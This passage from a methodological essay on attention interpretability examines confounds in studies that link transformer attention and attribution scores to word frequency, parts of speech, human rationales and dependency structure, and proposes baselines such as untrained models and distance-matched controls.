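Adding up attention over many occurrences creates a confound of its own, because a total grows with the number of things in it. This affects the interpretation of a study by Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026), in *Decoding Self-Attention*. They trained small transformers, each with two attention heads and about 6 million parameters, on speeches by the French president Emmanuel Macron, Latin texts by Cicero and plays by Shakespeare. For each pair of words *A* and *B*, they added up the attention between them over all 20-word segments of the training text:

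$$\alpha_{AB} = \sum_i \frac{\alpha^{(i)}_{AB} + \alpha^{(i)}_{BA}}{2}$$

They then compared these totals with the number of times the two words occurred near each other, using the 300 most frequent words in each collection. The correlations ranged from 80 to 97 per cent, depending on the language and on how near the words had to be:

| Maximum distance | French | Latin | English |
|---|---|---|---|
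| 40 words | 81.5 | 85.5 | 82.9 |
| 20 words | 80.2 | 87.6 | 84.1 |
| 10 words | 87.2 | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 words | 92.0 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| 2 words | 95.7 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| 1 word | 86.5 | 86.9 | 94.7 |

Vanni and colleagues conclude that attention mainly captures how often words occur together, and suggest that word counts could replace some of the computation in a transformer. The correlations between total attention and co-occurrence counts do not establish this. If every attention weight were the same, the total for each pair of words would be that weight multiplied by the number of times the pair occurred together. The totals would then correlate almost perfectly with the counts even if the model had learned nothing.

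The correlation can be high even when attention to individual occurrences follows the opposite pattern. Take three pairs of words, with invented weights:

| Pair | Times together | Average weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| B | 100 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.04 | 40.0 |

The totals correlate with the counts at more than 0.99, but the average weights correlate with them at −0.75. In this example the model gives common pairs less attention per occurrence, which the totals don't show. A better test would divide each total by the number of occurrences, or check whether trained weights produce a higher correlation than random ones.

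In the real table, the correlation for all three languages is highest when the count includes only words one or two places apart. This suggests that the models favoured nearby words, as we would expect from a position effect. Part of the pattern may instead come from the overlapping segments. If the segments advance one word at a time, two adjacent words appear together in 19 of them, while words ten places apart appear together in only ten.

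In plots of the attention totals, words also clustered by grammatical category. In the French speeches, for example, pronouns and auxiliaries appeared apart from nouns. But Vanni and colleagues report that ordinary tables of word co-occurrence give similar results. The clustering may therefore reflect which words occur together, so it is not separate evidence that the attention heads represent grammar.

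### An untrained copy of the model

Testing a model with the same design but random weights shows how much of a pattern comes from the architecture. The researcher uses the same documents and selection rule, then calculates the same enrichment ratios. If undivided attention totals favour subjects over objects just as strongly in the untrained model, the cause is probably position, because that model has learned nothing about English.

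This control matters because a randomised model, which has lost everything it learned, can still produce a plausible result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the internal vectors of Pythia models into features, and scored how well automatic descriptions explained those features. The scores for randomised models were much closer to those for trained models than to those for a control near chance. High scores therefore did not show that the features reflected something the model had learned.

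That study also randomised most of the model but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to vocabulary items before any attention takes place. An attention study could do the same. If a preference for nouns appeared in the otherwise randomised model with trained embeddings but not with random ones, information in the embeddings could produce it without trained attention heads.

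An untrained model already favours some tokens over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random token sequences to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked most likely to come next. In one 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, a single token out of about 50,000 came first for 10.2 per cent of the sequences. The favoured token changed with the random starting weights, so a fair comparison needs several untrained copies with different starting weights. Li and colleagues also traced attention sinks to a difference between positions that exists before training.

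Even then, comparing against the untrained copy cannot rule out frequency or predictability as explanations. A model learns both during training, so a response to rare words would appear only in the trained model. The comparison would show that the preference for nouns was learned, but researchers would still need matching or regression to show that the model had learned more than a preference for rare words.

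### What 67 models have in common

The controls so far concern properties of words. Maiorca and colleagues asked whether the ranking of words depends on which model produces it. They compared 67 models, ranging from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents covering 17 kinds of text. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers assigned each token's score to its characters before comparing the rankings.

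Individual models agreed less with each other (0.76) than with the consensus (0.87). Agreement rose slightly when the researchers removed punctuation and white space, so punctuation did not cause it. In a comparison of raw attention weights across models that share Pythia's tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text and still 0.72 after the researchers shuffled the words. Shuffling destroys most grammatical relations, so models can largely agree about which words to attend to without those relations, though they may attend to different words after shuffling than before.

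Maiorca and colleagues' regression on five groups of word properties, which covered 550 English prose documents, helps to show what the ranking reflects. The groups contained:

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Grammatical role | part of speech, dependency relation, depth in the sentence structure, number of dependent words |
| Surface form | length, punctuation, capital letters, start or end of a sentence |
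| Predictability | surprisal and uncertainty at the word and the next token |
| Frequency | counts in this collection and in outside sources |
| Position | place in the document |

Grammatical role was the best single group of predictors, followed by surface form, predictability and frequency. Position, whose effect the researchers had already removed, predicted nothing. All the groups together had reached a correlation of 0.52. When the researchers dropped one group at a time, the correlation fell most without grammatical role or predictability, and only a little without surface form or frequency.

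The contribution from grammatical labels does not prove that models respond to grammar itself. The grammatical group contains many separate labels, some of which nearly identify individual words. The relation det, for example, mostly marks "the", "a" and a few other words. Dropping frequency may have made little difference because word length, predictability and grammatical labels carry much of the same information. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the shared ranking does not align strongly with classical syntactic structure.

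Training produces the agreement. The researchers compared Pythia-410M's attention at 28 saved stages of training with the average of four fully trained models from other families. Agreement rose from near zero with random starting weights to 0.84 at the end, mostly in the first 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. It began only when the model predicted text better than a simple table of token pairs could. The experiment covered one model, one set of starting weights and 60 short passages, but it suggests that the shared ranking develops as a model learns to predict text.

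Models without attention show a similar pattern. Mamba and RWKV-4 have no attention heads, so the researchers instead measured how sensitive each model was to small changes in each token. For four Mamba models, this sensitivity correlated with the attention consensus at between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer. The small gap suggests that much of the shared pattern does not depend on the attention mechanism, although the comparison included only one transformer.

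Maiorca and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, proving that two models with nearly identical next-token predictions must also be sensitive to similar input tokens. The proof assumes that the models' predictions change smoothly with the input, depend on the most recent token, and depend less and less on distant tokens. It concerns sensitivity rather than attention, and the link between the two was found experimentally. Among 26 pairs of models with shared tokenizers, those with more similar predictions also had more similar sensitivity.

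A surplus of nouns in averaged attention may therefore reflect the text, and what any good next-word predictor does with it, rather than how one model reached a decision. For example, the rankings of instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.97 with those of their base models. The two kinds of model can respond very differently to the same prompt, and a grammatical profile they share cannot explain that difference.

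Researchers can check for this by applying the same selection rule to an unrelated model. If both models select about 1.19 times as many nouns as expected by chance, the ratio is not evidence of anything particular to the first. If their profiles differ, the difference is more likely to reflect a property of the first model, although only a deletion test could show whether the selected words affected its output. The 67-model result concerns attention added over all heads and averaged over all positions, so it does not rule out a distinctive pattern in a single head or in the attention from the position that produces an answer.

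## Reading a part-of-speech profile

A part-of-speech profile shows how common each word class is among the selected words, ideally beside its share of the comparison set. Averaged attention ranks the words of a document in a similar order in most language models, so a surplus of nouns may belong to the text. It may also come from the task that the model has learned, from the particular model, or from the method that selected the words. To separate these sources, a researcher changes one and keeps the others fixed:

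| Possible source | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The documents | Run one model on news reports and on questions |
| Task | The training task | Train copies of one model on two tasks, then run both on the same text |
| Model | The model | Run two unrelated models on the same text |
| Selection method | The scoring or the cut-off | Score the same text and model by attention and by deletion |

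Few published studies change only one of these, but most contain at least one comparison that comes close.

### Choosing one head out of 144

In their 2019 profile of GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found a head that gave nouns 43 per cent of its attention, against a mean of 21 per cent. This was not unusual, as for 13 of the 16 tags they examined, at least one head gave the tag more than double its mean share.

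All the heads process the same sentences, so the differences between them cannot come from the text alone. The differences are also unlikely to be sampling error, because the 10,000 sentences average about 28 tokens each, or roughly 277,000 attending positions in total. The figure for nouns would probably change little on another sample of Wikipedia.

With 144 heads, one can still easily reach twice the mean share for a tag. If the heads' shares were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 38 per cent of the mean, the highest of the 144 would be about twice the mean on average. For a tag with a mean share of 2 per cent, that standard deviation is less than one percentage point. The results for the 13 tags therefore show that heads vary a good deal, but not that GPT-2 has a specialised head for each tag. A better reference would be the highest share among the 144 heads of an untrained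 copy, measured in the same way.

The layers where the top heads occur are harder to explain as a result of selecting the highest scores. The five heads that gave proper nouns the largest shares were all in the last three layers, and the top five for determiners were all in the first four. If the top heads were scattered at random, the chance of the first result would be about 1 in 1,300 and of the second about 1 in 280. These figures overstate the evidence, because there were 16 tags in which to notice a pattern and the number of layers was not fixed in advance. Multiplying by 16 to account for the tags alone raises the chances to about 1 in 80 and 1 in 18. Vig and Belinkov suggest that deep heads focus on named entities, which may require more context. The determiner result may instead reflect token position, since many heads in the early layers attend by position rather than content.

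They also measured the attention that each word class gives. Only 7 of the 16 tags had a head at double the mean. Part of the pattern comes from leaving out attention to the first token, because words that attend mostly to that token then count for little. In the earliest layers, where heads attend little to the first token, each class gave a share of attention close to its frequency in the text. In a deep layer, a head that seems to attend mainly from punctuation may be one in which the other words attend mostly to the first token.

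Researchers still select heads this way. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which adds a memory to Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, compared the attention that verbs and other words received in each head and identified five "verb-selective" heads in layers 4 to 6. The system excludes determiners and prepositions, then picks the word with the highest total attention across these heads. It found the verb in 22 of 24 test items. With so few items, the true accuracy could be from about 74 to 98 per cent, and the paper calls the result "not statistically robust". Excluding determiners and prepositions also makes the task easier, so the heads only partly explain the accuracy.

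A profile from one trained model may not recur when the same design is trained again. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) checked for this by training models from three random starting points. When the training text had ordinary English function words, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to them. Changing the function words in the training text changed how concentrated this attention was. The preferences of individual heads therefore depend on the language a model was trained on as well as on its architecture.

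### BERT before and after training on six tasks

Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, offers a way to isolate the effect of the task. Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, predicted that tasks about grammar would draw BERT's attention towards function words, and tasks about meaning towards content words. BERT dates from 2018, so the results describe an old and small model. Their procedure for each layer was:

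1. Average the attention weights over the heads, leave out the special markers, and average the weights of split words.
2. For each word, select the other word to which it attends most.
3. Count the content words and function words among the selected words.
4. Divide each count by the total.

The last step should give two shares that add up to 1, but the published figures for the last layer do not:

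| Task | Content words, before and after | Function words, before and after | Implied share of content words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 1.27, 1.12 | 0.38, 0.73 | 70%, 69% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 1.32, 1.26 | 0.21, 0.37 | 71%, 71% |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 1.13, 1.15 | 0.70, 0.65 | 70%, 70% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 1.11, 1.15 | 0.79, 0.70 | 66%, 67% |
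| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 1.37, 1.17 | 0.17, 0.61 | 69%, 70% |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 1.33, 1.38 | 0.19, 0.08 | 71%, 71% |

A share cannot exceed 1, so the figures must be something other than the result of the printed formula. They behave like enrichment ratios. If content words make up a fraction *c* of the text and every word belongs to one of the two classes, the ratios *R* for content and function words have to satisfy

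$$c\,R_{\text{content}} + (1-c)\,R_{\text{function}} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1-R_{\text{function}}}{R_{\text{content}}-R_{\text{function}}}$$

The last column of the table gives *c* for all 12 pairs of figures. It always falls between 66 and 71 per cent and barely changes within a task, as it should if the text was the same before and after fine-tuning. Figures calculated another way would be unlikely to fit so well, so Jang and colleagues probably divided each share by the class's share of the text but left that division out of the formula.

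In the main result, the function-word figure for CoLA rises from 0.38 to 0.73. These figures are enrichment ratios, so function words went from about 12 to about 22 per cent of the selected words, while making up about 30 per cent of the text. Reading the ratios as shares would wrongly suggest a move from a minority to a large majority. After training on grammaticality, BERT's last layer still selected function words less often than a random draw would. The same is true of every other task in the table.

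Before fine-tuning, the model is the same for all six tasks, so differences in the figures come from the sentences. The function-word ratio at that stage ranges from 0.17 on the MNLI sentences to 0.79 on the QQP questions. That range of 0.62 is wider than the largest change that fine-tuning produced, which was 0.44. Anyone who compared two fine-tuned models, each on its own test set, could easily mistake a difference between texts for a difference between tasks.

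Comparing each model with its own starting point removes this problem, and all six changes went in the direction that Jang and colleagues report as supporting their hypothesis. The probability of guessing all six directions correctly by chance is 1 in 64. But Jang and colleagues describe MNLI as depending on both grammar and meaning, so although its function words rose, a fall would not have counted against their hypothesis. MRPC and QQP both test paraphrase recognition, yet one is classed as a grammatical task and the other as a semantic one. The content-word and function-word columns are not separate evidence, because each ratio follows from the other.

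Jang and colleagues report no significance tests and no repeated fine-tuning runs. The lack of repeated runs matters more, because fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds gives somewhat different weights. Readers can't tell whether the change of 0.05 for SST-2 is larger than the usual difference between two such runs. The changes for CoLA and MNLI are more likely to exceed that difference, but this is also a guess without repeated runs. Testing all six fine-tuned models on one shared set of sentences would also show whether the CoLA model favours function words in general or only in the short example sentences of its own test set.

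*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) provides a suitable significance test. It compared content words with function words on how strongly models favour early or recent ones. For each layer of each model, it shuffled words between the two classes 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. It reported a finding only if enough models agreed. It also left a scrambled version of one story out of the pool, because the same words would otherwise have counted twice.

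Jang and colleagues found a more stable pattern across layers. In all six fine-tuned models, the layers that attended most to content words were among layers 1, 10, 11 and 12, and those that attended most to function words were among layers 2, 4, 8 and 9. They take this as a general property of BERT's layers. However, all six models started from the same trained weights, so the pattern may have come from those weights and persisted through fine-tuning, in which case the six results are not independent. Testing a second BERT trained from scratch would show whether the pattern is specific to those weights.

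### Profiles of newer models

In the most recent broad study, an October 2026 comparison of 67 models, Maiorca and colleagues found that the division of attention among heads was much more specific to each model than the total. This division in a single document correlated at 0.95 with the same model's average over its other documents. A profile by layer or head is therefore more likely to reveal something about a particular model than a single profile of the whole model.

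*LayerCake* (2025) profiles attention by layer in Llama 2 7B (2023), measured from the first token of the answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention then shifted towards words for concepts up to layer 16. Attention to those words fell between layers 17 and 27 and rose again in the last four layers. Function words received little attention throughout.

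Punctuation marks can act as attention sinks, and the share of attention that sinks receive differs from layer to layer. This alone could produce the early peak, so the peak does not establish that the model processes structure first and meaning later. The figures are also shares of attention rather than enrichment ratios, so they do not account for how common each part of speech is. The low share for function words would be more notable if they made up half of the questions than if they made up a tenth.

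In translation models, how much attention punctuation attracts may depend on the training data. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) studies NLLB-200, which translates between 200 languages, and reports that punctuation marks received attention in proportion to their frequency in the training corpus. The language marker was also an attention sink. A surplus of commas among the tokens selected by attention in such a model would be weak evidence about the sentence it was translating.

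The way researchers scale a profile can hide most of the differences between its groups. *Integral Transformer* compared models by the attention they gave to four groups of tokens, including content words and function words, over 1,600 samples. It applied a softmax across the four groups to make the figures add up to 1. Softmax is a poor choice for numbers that are already shares, because it pulls them towards 25 per cent each. Shares of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent would become 35, 23, 22 and 20 per cent. Even if one group received all the attention, its score would be only 48 per cent. Two models with very different profiles could therefore look nearly alike. Dividing each figure by the total would have avoided this problem.

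Outside researchers cannot read the attention weights of closed models, so they have to score words in other ways. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) did this for short instructions added to a question, and found that nouns made up 47 to 66 per cent of the most important words in GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral and Llama 2. Base-form verbs came second in all four. The agreement between models is weak evidence, because the study used only seven instructions, which contained so few words that the results would often have to agree. The profile would probably be different for seven other instructions.

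*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) studied prompts that a search algorithm had assembled to produce a given output, and ranked their tokens by influence. Punctuation was the most common class among the single most influential tokens, although nouns were also common. Ordinary prompts also depended on punctuation and nouns. The choice of cut-off matters because counting only the top token in each prompt could give a different leading class from counting the top five.

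Punctuation selected by attention may be more than an artefact. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors at determiners and punctuation marks hold a surprising amount of information about the context, and that removing these tokens made models worse at two benchmarks. But a large share of attention does not show that a class is useful. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made GPT-2 and a small Llama model attend more to function words and punctuation, and found no effect on the models' behaviour.

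### Six attribution methods on one model

Seeing how much of a profile comes from the selection method requires keeping the model and text fixed. Kamp and colleagues did this by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then applied six attribution methods to 9,842 sentence pairs and selected each method's top four tokens for each pair. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other two, LIME and Partition SHAP, remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

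In one example from Kamp and colleagues, no two methods selected the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens were in at least one method's top four. Over the whole test set, Integrated Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient × Input formed one group, and the plain gradient, LIME, Partition SHAP and the words that people had marked formed another. They compared every member of one group with every member of the other on stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), punctuation and part of speech. Of these 36 chi-square comparisons, 25 were significant, while none of the comparisons within a group were.

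The number of significant tests is at best a rough guide, because the comparisons among six methods on one model overlap heavily. Integrated Gradient × Input alone accounts for 6 of the 11 non-significant results. The non-significant results within groups are also odd. Four tokens from each of 9,842 pairs make about 39,000 tokens per method, enough for a difference between 10 and 11 per cent to be highly significant, and the methods in a group are unlikely to match more closely than that on every measure. The tests may have used percentages or a much smaller sample instead of the full counts. If so, they would have missed real differences within groups, but the differences between groups would still hold.

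Comparing two studies helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the task. In 2020, Ramnath and colleagues applied Integrated Gradient to BERT on question answering, and punctuation made up about 10 per cent of the top five tokens. Kamp and colleagues found about the same share with the same method on a different task, while three other methods gave other results on their model. This suggests that the share of punctuation depends on the method. Stop words, however, made up about 10 per cent of the tokens in the older study and about 40 per cent in the newer one. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the task may be responsible, but the two studies also used different texts and models, which could explain the difference too.

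Attention was not among the six methods, so the study cannot show whether tokens selected by attention weight would resemble either group. The 10 per cent punctuation found with three gradient methods is no reason to expect the same figure from attention. The study does show how much the scoring method alone can affect a profile, and that applies to attention too. If attention-selected tokens in some model include many adjectives, the scoring method could be the cause, and a researcher can check by scoring the same sentences with a deletion method. A preference that appears under both methods is more likely to come from the model or the text.

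### Human rationales as a reference

A human rationale is the set of words that a person marked as the reason for a label. Researchers sometimes use human rationales in place of a comparison set, to test whether the selected words have the same grammatical profile as the words a person would choose. This does not test whether the selection departs from chance, since a selection can depart from chance and still not match the human profile.

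*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) provides the counts needed to ask both questions. The 2026 version covers four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. One of the tasks was to find signs of forced labour in news articles. The study compared three kinds of rationale: words that annotators marked, words that the model listed when prompted for its evidence, and words that scored highest under layer-wise relevance propagation. This attribution method works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens. For all three kinds, Brandl and Eberle analysed the top 5 per cent of tokens, ranked by how much masking them changed the model's answer or by attribution score.

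The following table gives their percentages for Llama 3.1 on one type of evidence, the abuse of vulnerable people. The figures in brackets are enrichment ratios, calculated from the shares that Brandl and Eberle report for the whole collection of articles:

| | All articles | Marked by people | Listed by the model | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 38.4 | 38.4 (1.00) | 35.3 (0.92) | 14.0 (0.37) |
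| Formatting tokens | 11.8 | 2.9 (0.24) | 3.3 (0.27) | 17.4 (1.48) |
| Names of places | 1.4 | 0.9 (0.62) | 1.0 (0.73) | 1.7 (1.18) |
| Names of organisations | 1.9 | 0.7 (0.37) | 1.4 (0.73) | 2.2 (1.17) |
| Names of people | 0.9 | 0.9 (1.03) | 1.0 (1.07) | 2.2 (2.51) |

People marked stop words at exactly the rate at which they occur in the articles, probably because annotators mark whole phrases, such as "in the fields", function words included. Attribution-based rationales differ from the articles because they consist of isolated tokens and contain few stop words. Human rationales contain almost three times as many, which a reader without the first column could mistake for a distinctive feature of how people annotate.

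There is a similar problem with names. Brandl and Eberle observe that attribution-based rationales usually contain more named entities than human ones, and for Llama 3.1 they also contain more than the articles do. For Mistral, names of organisations make up 0.98 per cent of the attribution-based tokens, slightly more than the 0.87 per cent in the human rationales but only about half their share of the articles. Compared with the articles, the same method on the same texts therefore selects too many organisations in one model and too few in another, which suggests that this part of the profile depends on the model.

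These ratios are approximate. The first column covers all 989 articles, while the rationales come only from articles that contain the evidence and that the model classified correctly. The models also split names into different numbers of tokens. Attribution scores cover the whole prompt, including the marker that opens the text, which explains some of the surplus of formatting tokens. The human column partly reflects Llama's behavior, because the ranking kept the marked words that most affected Llama's answer.

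The other tasks in the study show that a human profile depends strongly on the text and task. In claims about climate change, the words people marked most often were mainly nouns. In film reviews, they were a fairly even mixture of nouns, adjectives and adverbs, as one might expect when the label is an opinion. The words the models listed showed no clear difference from those people marked in either task.

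Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. They compared human rationales with attribution-based ones from the models. Both consisted mainly of nouns and adjectives, but the attribution-based rationales gave more importance to verbs, which annotators hardly ever marked. This held for three attribution methods, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them, though all three use gradients or a related calculation.

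Human rationales also depend on the instructions. Annotators marked about eight words on average when Eberle and colleagues asked why a person was a surgeon, but about four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than, say, a physician. In one biography, "medical degree" counted as evidence for the first question but not the second. The same model's selection of four words per biography could therefore match one set of rationales well and the other poorly.

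### Why matching human choices shows only plausibility

The annotators in these studies never examined the model. In the biography study, they received the correct occupation and looked for words that supported it. Their choices are evidence of what people consider a good reason for that label. Eberle and colleagues warn that these choices do not show how people reach a decision, since annotators mark the words afterwards. A model can also reach the same label in a different way, and the rationales would not show this.

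In the biographies, annotators marked no gendered words, but such words did appear among the models' top five tokens, especially for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the greatest gender imbalance. About 85 per cent of the surgeons in the data were men, so a model could improve its guesses by using "he" or "she". If a model did this, an attribution method that highlighted the pronoun would be more faithful than one that highlighted only "surgery", but it would match the human rationales less well. Its part-of-speech profile would also look worse, with more pronouns than expected among the nouns and adjectives.

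A rule that selected the nouns and adjectives in each biography, without using the model, would also produce a profile close to the human one. That profile would be the same for an accurate model, an inaccurate one and one that used only pronouns. A match on word classes is even weaker evidence than a match on the words themselves, because two selections can both be 60 per cent nouns and have no noun in common.

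This affects how to read the two groups that Kamp and colleagues found. The methods with human-like word classes also agreed more with each other and with the human rationales. This agreement does not show that they are the better methods, because the model may not share the annotators' preferences, and methods can agree because they make similar mistakes. Brandl and Eberle measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They measured plausibility by agreement with human rationales, and faithfulness by masking words and observing how the model's answer changed.

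### Kept tokens in memory-pruning papers

Papers on systems that discard stored tokens to save memory often describe the kept tokens in grammatical terms too, but many report no counts. *KVpop* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which tokens will receive attention later. It shows the last 112 tokens of one randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, and reports that the method dropped numbers more often than words such as "Thus" and "multiplies" or the symbol "=". *Cache What Lasts* bases its description on the first problem of a mathematics competition. It lists the ten tokens with the highest and lowest average scores, and shows individual heads that tended to keep numbers and operators.

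One paper reports that numbers tend to be dropped and the other that some heads keep them, although both used Qwen3 models and mathematical text. The two descriptions could both be right, since one counts how many heads in each layer kept a token and the other describes selected heads, but examples cannot settle whether they are. If 20 of the 112 tokens were numbers, and a head kept 40 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the rest, the gap of 20 points would have a standard error of about 12 points. More heads would not help much, because they would all be tested on the same 20 numbers.

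*Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (2026) shows that counting is feasible. Its models learn a gate between 0 and 1 for each token, with higher values for tokens to keep, and the paper reports the mean for each type of token on its whole test set. In one model, the mean was 0.178 for stop words, 0.281 for content words and 0.455 for white space. White space had the highest values across the models. *Cache What Lasts* found that its method discarded white space early, so systems evidently treat white space differently, and a result from one may not hold for another. The means allow token types to be compared, but they do not control for position or frequency, and the content-word category combines nouns with verbs.

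*LISA* (2026) shows the 256 tokens that its selection component ranked highest in each of two examples. They are mostly recent tokens, with some punctuation further back, and the paper calls these cases "illustrative rather than a proof". Examples are useful for deciding what to count. Brandl and Eberle gave OpenAI's GPT-5 up to 50 samples of each kind of rationale and asked for the main similarities and differences. They then tested its suggestions by using standard software to count stop words, formatting tokens and named entities. The percentages for Llama and Mistral come from these counts.

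## Testing dependency labels and dependency links

A dependency annotation labels each word's role and links the word to the one it depends on. Researchers can test whether words with certain roles, such as subject or object, are over-represented among the selected words, or whether attention runs between linked words. An attention head can pass one test and fail the other, so readers can't tell what "syntactic attention" means unless they know which test the researchers ran.

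### Both tests on one sentence

In "The dog chased a small cat", the root is "chased". "Dog" is its subject and "cat" is its object. "The" depends on "dog", while "a" and "small" depend on "cat". The invented head from the section on selection rules gave these weights, leaving out attention to the first word:

| Attending word | dog | chased | a | small | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | | | | |
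| chased | **0.40** | 0.10 | | | |
| a | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| cat | 0.25 | **0.15** | **0.05** | **0.05** | 0.20 |

The bold cells are pairs with a dependency link. All the cells add up to 2.50.

The role test uses the column totals. The subject, "dog", receives 1.05 units, or 42 per cent of the attention. It would have received 41 per cent if each position had spread its attention evenly, so this head hardly favours the subject. The link test adds up the bold cells, which gives 0.65 units, or 26 per cent.

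The role test counts attention to a word regardless of which word is attending. Of the 1.05 units of attention that "dog" receives, only the 0.40 from "chased" follows a link. If every word attended to the subject, the role test would give the highest possible score, even though most of the attention would be between words with no direct link.

A head that follows dependency links can also select certain roles more often than expected. Suppose a head in BERT, where a word can attend to words before and after it, always attended from each word to the word it depends on. It would select many roots and nouns with modifiers but few articles, because articles rarely have dependents. A role test would show a preference for roots even though the head was following links.

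### Dependency alignment and its baseline

Vig and Belinkov use the term dependency alignment for the share of a head's attention that falls on links:

$$\text{DepAl}_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,\text{dep}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here dep equals 1 if either word depends on the other, and 0 otherwise. They also calculated versions that count links in only one direction.

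Their baseline is the share of all token pairs that have a dependency link, regardless of attention. In the example, 4 of the 15 pairs (27 per cent) have a link, so an alignment of 26 per cent is no evidence that the attention head favours linked tokens.

This baseline drops as sentences get longer. A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of words, so the share of pairs with a link is 2/*n*. For a sentence of 28 words, about the average length in Vig and Belinkov's corpus, that is 7 per cent. One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread its attention roughly evenly over the previous tokens and had an alignment of 0.10.

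Any head that attends to nearby words can easily exceed 7 per cent, because most dependency links are short. Links in this corpus spanned 3.89 tokens on average.

### The previous-token head in GPT-2

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token. Its alignment of 0.42 is the highest of all 144 heads and about six times the baseline for a 28-word sentence, so by this comparison it would be the model's best grammatical head.

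Vig and Belinkov detected its dependence on position with a second measure, attention variability:

$$\text{Variability}_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The term with the bar is the average weight from position *i* to position *j* over all sentences. A head with the same pattern in every sentence scores 0, and the maximum is 1. Head 11 had the lowest score, 0.004.

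Variability exposes a head this rigid, but it gives no baseline for heads that respond partly to position and partly to content. A distance-matched baseline does:

$$B = \sum_{d} A(d)\,p(d)$$

*A*(*d*) is the share of the head's attention that spans a distance of *d* words, and *p*(*d*) is the share of word pairs at that distance that have a link. Nearly all of head 11's attention has a distance of 1, where *p* is 0.42. Its baseline is therefore 0.42 as well, which leaves nothing for grammar to explain. For the example sentence, the calculation is:

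| Distance | Attention | Pairs | Pairs with a link | Attention expected on links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 4 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 2.50 | 15 | 4 | 0.73 |

The baseline is 0.73 out of 2.50, or 29 per cent, slightly above the head's 26 per cent. In a real study, the researcher would estimate *p*(*d*) from the whole corpus.

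Distance also complicates the comparison of layers. Vig and Belinkov found that alignment was highest in the middle layers, but layer 4 contains the previous-token head. If all 12 heads count equally, this head adds 3.5 percentage points to the layer's average. In their role test, deeper layers gave more attention to subjects, and lower layers to determiners and auxiliaries. The deepest layers also attended over the longest distances, and English subjects tend to come early in the sentence, so distance may partly explain the role result too.

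In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, the heads that seemed to link verbs to their subjects had the same problem, since they attended to the previous or next token. In a separate test of semantic roles, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale, the researchers excluded sentences where the linked words were less than two tokens apart. This rules out heads that attend only to neighbouring tokens, but not a head that always attends two tokens back.

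The study also tested attention to subjects and objects. After further training on three tasks, some heads attended more to direct objects, but these attention weights were negligible compared with those on BERT's special markers. Those markers are attention sinks, so the weight on almost any ordinary word would look negligible by comparison. Comparing objects with other ordinary words would have been a better test.

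### What single heads in BERT recover

Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a simple parser. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention as its predicted dependency partner. The best head recovered 34.5 per cent of links, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word. No head came close to parsing whole sentences, but some were accurate on individual types of relation.

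The table below compares the best head for each relation with the best fixed-distance rule. The distances come from *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which used the same newspaper treebank. A distance of 1 means the words are adjacent.

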